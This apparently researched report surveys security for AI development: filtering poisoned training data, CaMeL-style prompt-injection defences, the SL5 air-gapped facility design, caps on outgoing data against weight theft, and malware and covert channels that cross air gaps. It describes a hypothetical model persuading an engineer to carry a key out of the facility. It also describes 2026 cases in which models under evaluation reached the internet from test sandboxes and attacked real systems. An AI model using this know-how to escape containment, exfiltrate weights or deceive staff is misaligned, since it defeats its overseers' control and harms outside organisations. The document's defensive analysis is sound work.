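The draft is inconsistent about how much people must review. In its overview, all external data waits in the staging area for both automated detection and human review. The detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, so nobody has to read a file that the detectors pass. If an organisation can't review all the quarantined data, the rules allow it to review a sample.

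People probably couldn't read everything in a training set, and even reviewing only what the detectors flag could be a heavy burden. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 10 million harmless documents, reviewers would have 100,000 to read. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce that number but let more attacks through.

An imperfect filter still makes poisoning harder. Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents to reach the training run. If the filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 2,500, and if it removes 99%, about 25,000. This assumes that the attacker can't predict which documents will pass, but a capable attacker would test documents on similar detectors first. Some poisoning is also hard to recognise. Souly and colleagues mention a 2025 technique that teaches a model responses to chosen prompts without showing them in the training data, so filtering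 alone can't rule out a backdoor.

The filter offers less protection against prompt injection, since a single file may be enough for an attack. If the detector is a language model, it can also be a target, because it has to read the suspicious text to judge it. Thiergart and colleagues require detectors to resist attempts to bypass them, but concede that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They believe fully addressing the threat will take breakthroughs, and are unsure whether these will come.

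That is a large gap in a standard meant to withstand the most capable states. The draft still requires the staging area, along with investment in detection research, and invites proposals for designs that would reduce the threat in other ways.

### Limiting what a model can do after reading

One such design restricts what attacks can do when they get past the filter. In the simplest version, the software around the assistant removes certain tools once the assistant has read outside material. After reading the maintenance manual, the assistant could still write a summary, but it couldn't delete files, change settings or send messages until a new session began. Alternatively, a person could approve each of these actions. Both versions make the assistant less useful, since many people want an assistant that can read a message and act on it.

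A sandbox restricts tools more crudely, without checking where the information in a request came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where a hijacked assistant can still send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tracks where information came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The reading model processes outside material, has no tools, and returns only the values the plan needs, such as a name or a date. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against the operator's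 rules before each tool call.

Suppose an employee wants to message a colleague, Bob, about a meeting. The plan is to fetch the messages in a shared channel, have the reading model find Bob's email address in them, and send the message to that address. A hidden instruction in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the channel, but it could make the reading model return a stranger's address instead of Bob's. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted source, so a rule against untrusted recipients stops the message.

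The same rule also blocks the message when the address is correct. The employee then has to supply Bob's address, or the operator has to relax the rule and accept the risk. CaMeL is also poorly suited to open-ended requests, such as an instruction to do whatever an email asks, because the planning model can't base a plan on text it hasn't seen.

Another drawback is that CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so the assistant may do a lot of work before a rule stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. Their software maps every order in which the plan's steps could happen, then searches for one that breaks a rule.

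One rule, for a team that handles cyberattacks, requires approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network. If a route through the plan skips the approval, the software describes that route to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map of the plan simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans. The check also can't evaluate rules that depend on values known only when the plan runs, so CaMeL still checks those during the run.

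The rules are only as reliable as the interpreter's record of where each value came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises writing the plans in Python because several of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. CaMeL reduces this difficulty by accepting only a restricted version of Python, which excludes arbitrary loops, for example.

Because the interpreter applies its rules to actions, it can block some harmful ones even when the plan is corrupt, for example if someone has poisoned the planning model's weights. But CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy. If an employee pastes the manual into the request instead of pointing the assistant to the file, the planning model reads the hidden sentence as part of that request.

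CaMeL also does little to stop false content that involves no forbidden action. Even if the employee supplies the manual as a file, the reading model may return a summary that ends with a pancake recipe, and nothing in that summary would cause the interpreter to withhold it. The employee would easily spot the recipe. But if the hidden sentence had instructed the model to give a different pressure limit, the employee would have to compare the summary with the manual to notice the change, and would then need to know which was wrong.

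## How an air-gapped AI facility is built

A company could isolate a few servers by unplugging a cable and locking the door, but a frontier developer has to isolate thousands of accelerators and the people who work on them, and its attackers may have a billion dollars to spend. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is a detailed public plan for this. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from frontier AI developers. The June 2026 web edition, which includes the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, keeps the design published in March.

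The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It is meant mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best model is worth more doing that research than answering customers. The public cannot reach any part of the facility.

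### From the fence to the shielded rooms

Most of the building rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for handling especially sensitive secrets. The outer layers may include a fence, checks at the building's entrance and controlled areas around the protected rooms. They are meant to make it more likely that someone notices an intruder before the intruder reaches those rooms.

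The protected rooms are called Red Zones. Any system with a network path to the weights or other protected secrets must be in one. A Black Zone has no such path. Both can be in the same building, but no network may connect them.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a closed shell with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and any windows must be shielded and impossible to open. There must be no gaps where ducts and cables pass through the shell. The shell also blocks radio emissions, and separate power conditioning stops anyone from learning about the work inside by analysing the power line. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

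The entrance is a vestibule with two interlocking doors. It checks each person's identity and detects anyone following them in. After an alarm, guards must respond within fifteen minutes if protected material is locked in approved containers, and within five if it isn't. Running servers can't be locked in such containers, so the five-minute limit probably applies to most of a data centre.

Only people with the highest of the five vetting grades may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including visiting engineers and holders of the second-highest grade, must be escorted continuously by someone with the highest grade. This rule could be very awkward for research because every terminal on the protected network is in a Red Zone. Even a researcher who never touches the weights would need the top grade or a constant escort.

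The developer's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that the building meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The isolated network and the weight enclaves

Inside the Red Zones, the draft places the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive models' weights in separate inner areas called weight enclaves.

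| Area | Work allowed | Network connections |
|---|---|---|
| Black Zone | Work that needs no protected information | None to the protected network |
| Outer part of the protected network | Model development, lower-risk models, experiments that AI models write and run in confined environments | Encrypted links to the developer's other Red Zones; a guarded connection to the enclaves |
| Weight enclave | Training, running and fine-tuning the most sensitive models; research into their internal workings | The guarded connection to the outer network, with a cap on outgoing data |

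The most capable model can still contribute to experiments from inside the enclave. It might write a plan and send it to the outer network, where a less capable model writes and runs the code. That way, no untested code runs alongside the stronger model's weights.

Thiergart and colleagues use the term "air-gapped" loosely when they also apply it to the enclaves, because each enclave is connected to the outer network. Approved code enters through that connection, and requests and answers pass through it too. An intruder who controlled a machine in the outer network could send requests to the model or look for a flaw in the equipment guarding the enclave's boundary. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

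### Encrypted links between sites

The draft allows a developer's researchers to work far from its data centres, in a San Francisco office for example, and join the protected network over an encrypted link, provided the office has its own Red Zone. At each end, the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that if one has a flaw or a hidden back door, the other still protects the data. When encrypted traffic from an enclave leaves the Red Zone for a nearby building, the cable must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit.

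A site with such a link is not air-gapped by Shirey's definition. The long-distance cable may pass through equipment that other companies own. Someone with access to the cable can cut it, measure how much traffic it carries, or store the traffic to try to decrypt it years later. They can also send data to the outermost encryption device in search of a flaw, whereas a true air gap would give them no device to attack. The network stays closed to outsiders only while the encryption works. An intruder who gets into the least secure site is also on the same network as all the others.

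Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The question is still in the June edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*. US government agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the one in the draft. Other companies can't, and the draft also leaves open whether they need to.

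Extra encryption also makes the link less reliable. The devices should fail closed, meaning a broken one blocks all traffic. If each of the four devices on a link works 99.9% of the time and they fail at different times, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. A spare route would help, but the task force hasn't decided how to design one.

The draft avoids sending the weights over long-distance links. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, enclaves may not connect directly to each other, and any transfer too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted disks.

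### A cap on outgoing data

The cap exploits the size of the weights. If a file contains S bytes and the connection carries B bits per second, sending the file takes

t = 8S/B

seconds, because a byte contains eight bits. One terabyte of weights at one megabit per second takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave still can't send the weights any faster.

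Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that the large size of model weights gives their defenders an advantage that defenders of emails or source code lack. It considers limiting the total amount of data that the servers may ever upload, which is stricter than limiting upload speed. A speed limit only delays the theft of the weights, while a total limit smaller than the weights makes it impossible to steal all of them over the network.

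The delay helps if someone notices the theft in time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 39% of the time.

Brown and colleagues also found that S can be much smaller than the size of the weights on disk. They estimate that a thief willing to retrain the stolen model afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. With 16-fold compression, the thief could extract the terabyte in under six days, and their chance of success would rise to about 94%. The 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The case for higher ratios rests partly on signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier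 to steal.

A cautious developer would therefore base the cap on the compressed size. Rearranging the formula gives B = 8S/t. For the theft of a terabyte to take a year, the cap has to be about 250,000 bits per second, or 2,500 if the thief can compress the weights by a factor of 100. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, 2,500 bits per second is about 80 tokens per second. That might be enough for one or two conversations at once, but not for a research department.

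Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave can stay within a tight cap on outgoing data by removing a model's written reasoning before sending its answer, combining many results into one, or keeping data-heavy work inside. They don't propose a specific cap, and they warn that capping works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

Compression can also help the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a developer could lower the cap on outgoing data without withholding useful answers. The paper also proposes that the most capable model should only answer questions from a weaker model outside, using a strictly limited number of bits, while the weaker model writes the full text. Early confinement proposals similarly limited an AI to a few yes-or-no answers, though here the main aim is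 to keep the weights inside the facility.

The bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect short pieces of information. A 256-bit cryptographic key crosses a one-megabit connection in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a page describing a new training method takes about a fortieth of a second. Some secrets can get out without using the network. RAND noted in 2024 that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some research insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A competitor who collects enough of a model's ordinary answers can also train another model to imitate it.

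The cap also doesn't apply to disks. A courier who delivers a one-terabyte disk in a day moves data about 93 times as fast as the one-megabit connection, so the rules for handling disks matter at least as much as the cap.

Developers can cap outgoing data without an air gap. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits when it launched Claude Opus 4, a model that customers reach over the internet. Security systems can detect a theft in progress from unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult. It also found that setting limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

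### One-way links

In a typical data diode, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side, which can't send light back. The receiver therefore can't report that a file arrived damaged, so the sender has to send important files more than once or add extra data that lets the receiver repair them.

In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (2026), Srinivasan and Vasu use one-way links in what they call a Sovereign AI Architecture. They have filed a provisional patent application on parts of it. Their example is a clinic terminal that has no network interface and runs its model entirely on the device. It receives updates and encrypted patient data either by satellite or terrestrial broadcast, using a receiver with no transmitter, or through a data diode. The terminal's camera reads a temporary decryption key from a code on the patient's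 phone. When the session ends, the terminal displays the results as a code for the phone to scan.

Srinivasan and Vasu define a remote adversary as one with the network capabilities of a state, who can control any machine on the clinic's networks, alter any traffic and work through a supplier's compromised network. Anyone who can touch the terminal, plug in a USB device, show anything to the camera or operate a radio transmitter near the antenna counts as a physical adversary, not a remote one.

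To take over the terminal, the remote adversary needs a channel that the terminal reads from, that the adversary can write to, and that the adversary can reach without being physically present or operating radio equipment. Srinivasan and Vasu check the broadcast receiver, USB ports, camera, microphone and screen, and conclude that none of them meets all three conditions.

They also give a simpler argument about worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. They treat the clinic's network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines. A network worm can only travel along the lines. A terminal with no network interface isn't on the graph, so the worm can't reach it, however many other machines it infects. This argument is more convincing because it relies only on the terminal having no network interface, which an inspector can check.

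The broader result depends heavily on what counts as a physical attack. An attack from a powerful transmitter many miles away counts as physical. So does an attack by a hacker on another continent who has taken over the patient's phone, because the phone is in the room. Most people would call both attacks remote. The phone is a plausible target because it connects to the internet and shows codes to the terminal's camera.

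The argument also assumes that nobody tampered with the hardware before delivery, that the terminal checks the signature on all broadcast data before processing it, and that the broadcast operator is trustworthy. An intruder who stole the operator's signing key could send a malicious update to every terminal at once. Srinivasan and Vasu class this as a supply-chain attack, though the intruder might carry it out entirely over the internet. They don't claim that the terminal's software is free of faults, and a signature check wouldn't stop a hidden instruction in a correctly signed patient record.

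They go too far when they extend the whole argument to an ordinary network connection with outgoing traffic blocked in software. A machine with such a connection has a network interface, so it is back on the graph. The block also lasts only as long as the software enforcing it works properly.

The same formula, t = 8S/B, gives the time for an update. Srinivasan and Vasu's prototype runs a 2-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by frontier standards. The model is about a gigabyte and takes about two and a half minutes to broadcast. At that speed, a 35-gigabyte model would take nearly an hour and a half, and a one-terabyte model almost 42 hours. An order to shut down a terminal has to wait for the next broadcast, and the terminal can't confirm receipt.

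A data centre that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so a single data diode isn't enough. The design in RAND's August 2026 report divides the data centre into separate parts and combines data diodes with formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proven to follow certain rules. The protocols matter because a pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions lets data both in and out. The diodes fix the data's route, but something else has to control its contents.

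### What isolation costs

On a connected server, an engineer can download a software fix in a minute. In the SL5 design, the fix first waits in the staging area for screening. If it is meant for an enclave, it must also be tested and signed. If the fix doesn't work, nobody can open an interactive coding session in the enclave to find out why, so the engineer has to reproduce the fault elsewhere and send another fix through the same process.

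Staffing is also expensive. Employees at every grade fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two grades, the developer also interviews candidates and their references. The developer rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. From the third grade up, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they also have to give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they accept further restrictions that continue after they leave.

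Private employers can only use records they may lawfully see, so Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help with vetting, perhaps through classified contracts or a new law. They also question whether the monitoring they want is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois. They haven't worked out how to screen people who aren't US citizens, which is a serious gap because the industry recruits researchers from around the world.

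A developer has to plan the buildings years ahead and can't add the required features at short notice, so it must commit the money before it knows how badly it will need the protection. It is also still unclear how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression equipment that Red Zones share.

Training across several sites may be the hardest problem. A developer might do this if no single site has enough electricity or chips. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and an update can be about as large as the model. Conventional training may require an exchange every few seconds, but a one-terabyte update would take 93 days to leave an enclave at one megabit per second.

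Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative solution for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Each site would work alone for a day, and couriers would then exchange the updates on encrypted disks. This would be very different from current practice, and they concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. The June edition still includes a request for better ideas. Until someone finds one, a developer that wants SL5 protection may have to fit each training run into a single facility.

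### Isolated systems in government use

Governments already run AI models on air-gapped networks, often ones they had isolated for other reasons. In May 2024, Microsoft said it had put GPT-4 to use for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read files that users gave it but didn't learn from them. Google offers its Gemini models on an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run on their own premises. In 2025, Google announced that the US government had authorised this version for secret and top-secret work.

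These systems run models that the developer has already trained, so they avoid the problem of training across sites. Their isolation mainly protects the customer's secrets, whereas an SL5 facility protects the developer's weights and research.

Another reason for isolation is to protect training data. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes a draft from the US standards institute NIST, which advises that AI data centres "sometimes" need physical air-gapping to keep training sets "untainted and legally compliant". Air-gapping helps prevent a remote intruder from altering a stored dataset, but it doesn't protect against documents poisoned before they arrived.

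## What can still cross an air gap

Someone has to carry training documents, software fixes, replacement parts and disks of updated weights into an isolated facility. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) argues that security depends on every channel that is ever connected, so counting only the links connected during an inspection is the wrong test. An inspector who visits between deliveries will find no link to the outside and can truthfully report that the site is disconnected.

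### Counting channels over time

Takashita distinguishes channels that are always open from those that open only at one point in a repeating cycle. An inspector who arrives at a random moment will usually see only the first kind, but a defender who wants to keep the two sides apart permanently has to block every channel of both kinds. An air-gapped site has no channels that are always open, but its deliveries are channels of the second kind.

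Suppose the isolated company brings in two disks every Monday between 10 and 11 a.m., one with new documents for the assistant and one with software updates. R has two members and T is 168 hours. An inspector who comes at a random hour will find nothing connected 167 times out of 168. Even an inspector who watches for 24 hours, starting at a random time, has a one-in-seven chance (24/168) of seeing the transfer.

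Knowing the delivery timetable makes a defender's job easier, because there are two disks to check once a week. Fortnightly deliveries would halve the work. But the defender has to scan each disk after the last file is added and before the server reads it. A scan on Sunday misses a file added on Monday morning, and by Monday afternoon the server has already read the disk.

The facility's own staff carry the disks, so they set the timetable. Takashita concludes that the only exposures left are unlisted channels and badly timed checks. That seems too optimistic, because a well-timed check in the model blocks a channel completely, while a real virus scanner detects only some malicious programs and doesn't check ordinary text for hostile instructions.

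Listing every channel is also hard. Takashita built software that traces which of a program's functions could lead to dangerous actions, such as launching another program. The software first found three such functions in Takashita's own note-taking application, then 11 after Takashita fixed two blind spots in the software. Building managers have no source code to search, so their lists are probably less complete.

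### Removable media

Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, reached the plant's isolated network on removable media. Someone had to plug in a drive, and a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files then let the worm run without anyone choosing to open it. Some of its files carried valid signatures because the attackers had stolen signing keys from two hardware companies. An inspector could have confirmed that the Natanz network had no outside connections and still missed the worm.

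Most attackers who cross air gaps want to spy. The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware toolkits then publicly known to target air-gapped networks, some of which appeared 15 years apart. All were built for espionage, though at least one could also do sabotage. All attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap.

Most of these toolkits let the attacker work from a distance. The attacker first infects an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, often with an ordinary malicious email. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. When an employee later uses the drive on the isolated network, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is plugged back into the connected computer, the malware on that computer sends the files to the attacker.

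About half of the toolkits could only bring data out. The others could also carry commands in, which gives the attacker a remote connection limited by how often the employee goes between the two computers. This is remote injection because the attacker never goes near the building.

The malicious code still has to run on the isolated computer. ESET found that attackers did this by exploiting a flaw that runs the code automatically, by tricking an employee into opening a disguised file, or by having a collaborator start it on purpose. More than 75% of the toolkits used malicious shortcuts or Windows' autorun feature. Microsoft had fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts over the previous decade, but an isolated computer gets such fixes only when someone carries them in, so old flaws can remain unpatched for longer.

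Attackers have kept using USB drives to cross air gaps. ESET described two toolsets that the espionage group GoldenJackal used for this, one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and the other against a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. In the embassy attack, a drive infected the isolated computer, carried a description of it back to the attackers, and on its next trip delivered programs they had chosen based on that description. ESET never found out how the group got into the first connected computer.

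*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a similar campaign by a North Korean group. The security company Zscaler discovered the campaign in December 2025. The group's malware uses removable drives to pass commands and stolen files in both directions. Park doesn't name any isolated network that the group breached, so the campaign is evidence of what the group is trying to do but not of how often it succeeds.

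Employees can also bring malware across an air gap without any attacker directing them. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026) recounts a September 2026 report by Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, on an infected USB drive at a regional headquarters. A member of the force had brought the drive in against the rules, and the headquarters registered it as equipment during the response to the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake. Staff used it from April 2024, including on systems separated from the internet, without doing the virus check required at every use. Nobody detected the malware until February 2025.

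The malware could only copy itself, and the defence ministry found no sign that it had spread or that information had leaked. This was luck, since the same lapse would have let in more harmful malware.

Infected drives aren't especially rare. After press reports about the army's drive, Mie Prefecture checked more than 10,000 USB drives in its offices and found malware on 47, all of it old and inactive (林, 2026, *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知*). A facility that took a different drive from such a collection each week without checking it would have about a one-in-five chance of bringing in an infected one within a year (1 − 0.9953⁵²).

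Defenders can switch off autorun, allow only registered drives and scan each one during transfer. ESET also recommends keeping security software on the isolated computers up to date, because it can often block whole classes of attack. A facility that never lets an incoming drive leave also prevents malware from using it to reply to the attacker. None of this stops a new kind of malware that doesn't need to reply and that the scanner doesn't recognise.

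The historical record probably understates the problem. Security companies discover much of the malware they know about through reports that their software sends over the internet, and isolated computers send none. ESET notes that several of the toolkits were active for many years before anyone exposed them.

### Suppliers and maintenance visits

The Japanese army never established where its drive came from. According to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Bitdefender, online retailers have sold counterfeit drives with the same malware already on them, for 30 to 50 percent less than the genuine brands. Nikkei Asia traced the drives to seller accounts in China and reported infections at Japanese factories and research facilities. The ministry hasn't confirmed any link to China. If the report is right, the malware could reach buyers without the seller knowing who they were.

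An altered chip or software library behind an air gap can't contact the attacker for instructions. The attacker has to decide in advance what it will do, such as corrupt calculations after a certain date, or combine it with another route that carries information across the gap.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to list their suppliers by how critical each one's parts are and to assess the suppliers continuously against a security baseline. Suppliers would have to pass the requirements on to their own contractors. Developers would also inspect and test components for tampering and counterfeiting, and buy from a range of suppliers "where feasible".

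It often won't be feasible for AI accelerators, since very few companies make chips suitable for frontier training. Tests are also better at catching a crude counterfeit than a small, deliberate change made in a genuine factory. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might tamper with software and training data together, so that each makes the other more damaging. Separate teams checking the software and the data could each miss the connection.

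Maintenance creates channels that a list of deliveries may leave out. Suppose a cooling unit inside the facility fails, and the manufacturer's engineer diagnoses it by connecting a laptop that was on the internet that morning. In Takashita's terms, the laptop is another member of R, but it doesn't arrive on a fixed schedule because nobody knows when the next unit will fail.

The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, includes inspecting maintenance tools for unauthorised changes and checking diagnostic media for malicious code before use. Keeping a diagnostic laptop permanently inside would be safer, but the manufacturer still has to supply its software and updates. The SL5 draft's escort rule offers limited protection, because an escort can see the engineer plug in a cable but may not know what the laptop is sending.

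Data can also leave during repairs. A failed storage drive may still hold part of a model's weights, and the manufacturer may want the drive back before honouring the warranty. The same US controls let an organisation wipe the equipment, destroy it or keep it. Wiping is difficult if the drive is too damaged to respond, so destruction is the safer choice for anything that has held weights.

### Insiders and people who are persuaded

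A few of the toolkits in ESET's survey used no internet-connected computer. They apparently depended on an agent or collaborator on site, who prepared the drive, started the malware on the isolated machine and carried the results away. With such help, an attacker doesn't need a flaw in Windows or a careless employee.

Military users of air gaps also worry about insiders. *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes the insider threat to India's air-gapped defence networks. The article followed a warning by the head of the country's air force.

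An insider can learn when the checks happen. Takashita's formulas imply that watching for less than the full cycle gives no protection against an attacker who waits to cross until the defender has stopped watching. Occasional searches of bags and desks are therefore weak against someone who can wait. A rule that applies at every crossing, such as the SL5 draft's requirement for two cleared people in a Red Zone, is stronger.

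The two-person rule fails if both people work for the attacker, or if one doesn't understand what the other is doing. Vetting may not keep an attacker's people out, since attackers in RAND's top category might already have someone on staff before a developer decides to isolate any systems.

People who mean no harm can be just as useful to an attacker. ESET believes that in GoldenJackal's attack on the embassy, the malware posed as a folder the employee had been using. Other attackers have put a decoy document or an altered software installer on the drive. In these cases the employee is authorised to carry the drive and has a sensible reason for opening the file.

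An AI model might also persuade a person to carry data across the gap. Early writers on confinement worried that a model would argue for its own release, but a smaller request could be enough. A model that helps to run a facility could report a fault and ask an engineer to take a diagnostic file to the outside network for analysis. Engineers do this for real faults, so the engineer would have no reason to find the request odd. The file could contain a key or a message to somebody outside.

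A developer could require whoever approves the transfer to confirm the fault independently. The developer could also limit the size and format of outgoing files, although even a small plain text file can contain a key.

### Covert channels

Unlike the routes described so far, a covert channel doesn't need a person to carry anything across the gap. It transmits information through something not meant for that purpose, such as the heat, sound or radio signals a computer gives off. Malware on an isolated computer can vary these emissions in a pattern that a nearby receiver can decode.

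Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many of these channels. The table gives results from six of their papers: *BitWhisper* (2015) on heat, *Fansmitter* (2016) on sound, *LED-it-GO* (2017) on light, *PowerHammer* (2018) on power lines, *ODINI* (2018) on magnetic fields and *RAMBO* (2024) on radio. The last column shows how long it would take to send a 256-bit key at the highest rate given.

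| Channel | Highest published rate | Distance and receiver | Time for a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from the computer | 8 bits an hour | Up to 40 cm, to a second infected computer | 32 hours |
| Sound of the cooling fans | 900 bits an hour | Up to 8 metres, to a phone in the same room | 17 minutes |
| Magnetic field of the processor | 40 bits a second | About 1.5 metres, to a magnetic sensor | 6 seconds |
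| Power consumption | 1,000 bits a second | A probe on the cable feeding the computer; 10 bits a second at the building's electrical panel | A quarter of a second |
| Radio signals from the memory | 1,000 bits a second | A few metres, and up to 7 metres at lower speeds, to a radio receiver | A quarter of a second |
| Flickering of the disk-drive light | 4,000 bits a second | Line of sight, to a light sensor; cameras are much slower | Under a tenth of a second |

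In these experiments, the researchers installed the transmitting software themselves, knew where to put the receiver, and usually listened to one or a few computers. A data hall contains thousands of machines whose fans and power supplies all produce similar noise, so the rates there would probably be lower. However, an attacker with a good receiver and months to listen could repeat a short message many times.

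Most of these channels need malware on the isolated computer, so the attacker must already have crossed the gap by another route. Some need no malware. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a receiver could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its ordinary radio emissions, without any change to the computer.

New channels appear regularly. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one that signals by controlling a computer's USB power, including by changing how a phone charges. It too works only from an already compromised computer. Banning phones from a site would remove that receiver, but a list of channels from before October 2026 would not have included this channel.

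What an attacker can do with a covert channel depends on the size of the payload. At 1,000 bits per second, dividing size by speed gives these times:

| Payload | Size | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second |
| Page describing a training method | About 25,000 bits | 25 seconds |
| Terabyte of weights, compressed 100 times | 80 billion bits | About two and a half years |
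| Terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits | About 250 years |

Nobody is likely to steal a frontier model directly this way. Even if the model were compressed 100-fold, the most Brown and colleagues considered possible, a receiver would have to stay in place for two and a half years.

An attacker who already has the encrypted weights may need only the key to read them. For example, couriers carry encrypted disks between weight enclaves. An attacker who copied one of these disks and then received its key over a covert channel could read everything on it. Keeping the key in a chip that can't export it would make this much harder.

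Covert channels can also carry commands into an isolated computer if it has something that can act as a receiver. *BitWhisper* worked in both directions because each computer's own temperature sensors could detect heat from the other. It could send a one-byte command in an hour, enough to activate malware waiting for a signal.

### Emission shielding

Governments have for decades protected secret equipment against emissions that could reveal its data, and the US programme for this is called TEMPEST. The radio shielding and power conditioning around Red Zones come from this programme, which also keeps outsiders' receivers at a distance. Thiergart and colleagues add shielded racks for the machines in weight enclaves that process the most sensitive models. The ban on phones, cameras and microphones removes many of the kinds of receiver used in Guri's experiments.

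A metal enclosure that stops radio waves may still let low-frequency magnetic fields through, which the *ODINI* experiments were designed to show. The range was only about a metre and a half, so a developer can address this by controlling who and what gets that close to a rack, though an insider could still bring a concealed sensor within range. Heat and sound need other measures, such as keeping isolated and connected computers apart and soundproofing the walls.

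There is little evidence that attackers use covert channels. ESET found no actual or suspected use in the 17 toolkits, and no publicly analysed case elsewhere, despite some alleged sightings. It therefore advises defenders to block the methods attackers have used, above all USB drives, before addressing those that exist only in research. The later GoldenJackal and APT37 cases further support that advice.

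This is surely the right order for most organisations. A developer that wants SL5 protection has a harder decision, because its presumed attacker is years ahead of public research and would take care not to appear in a survey. The developer can change its rules on USB drives in an afternoon, but it has to build shielding into the walls when it constructs the facility. Thiergart and colleagues leave partly open how much shielding is needed, which depends on whether the developer mainly fears the theft of weights and keys or also wants protection against sabotage, escaping models and the theft of research ideas.

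## The 2026 failures of isolated test environments

The AI models that reached the internet from supposedly closed test environments in 2026 all used ordinary network connections that people had left in place, not heat, sound or radio. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed such cases that summer. In July, models also attacked real targets during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately connected them to the internet.

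All these cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In a typical evaluation, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides data on a simulated network and instructs the model to break in and retrieve it. To find out how dangerous the model could be, the tester switches off the filters that normally stop customers from using it in an attack. That leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside.

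| Case | Isolation | What stayed connected | Time until discovery | Harm outside | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Sandboxes without direct internet access | An internal package service | 54 days from the first unintended access to the alert that led to a shutdown | Break-in at Hugging Face; misuse of accounts or systems at other services | Several network barriers that don't depend on one another |
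| Anthropic, four incidents from January | None in practice, because of a setup error | The open internet | Up to seven months | Unauthorised access to several organisations' systems | Offline sandboxes by default, with a check before each evaluation |
| AISI, July | Virtual machines that kept the models away from AISI's other systems | The open internet, on purpose | Three days | None that AISI could find | Internet access only with a specific justification |

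### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes were simulated computers in the cloud, and many had no direct internet access. Models often need to install software during a task, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from Artifactory, a package service on its internal network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading packages. Artifactory was therefore the only program between a model in a sandbox and the internet.

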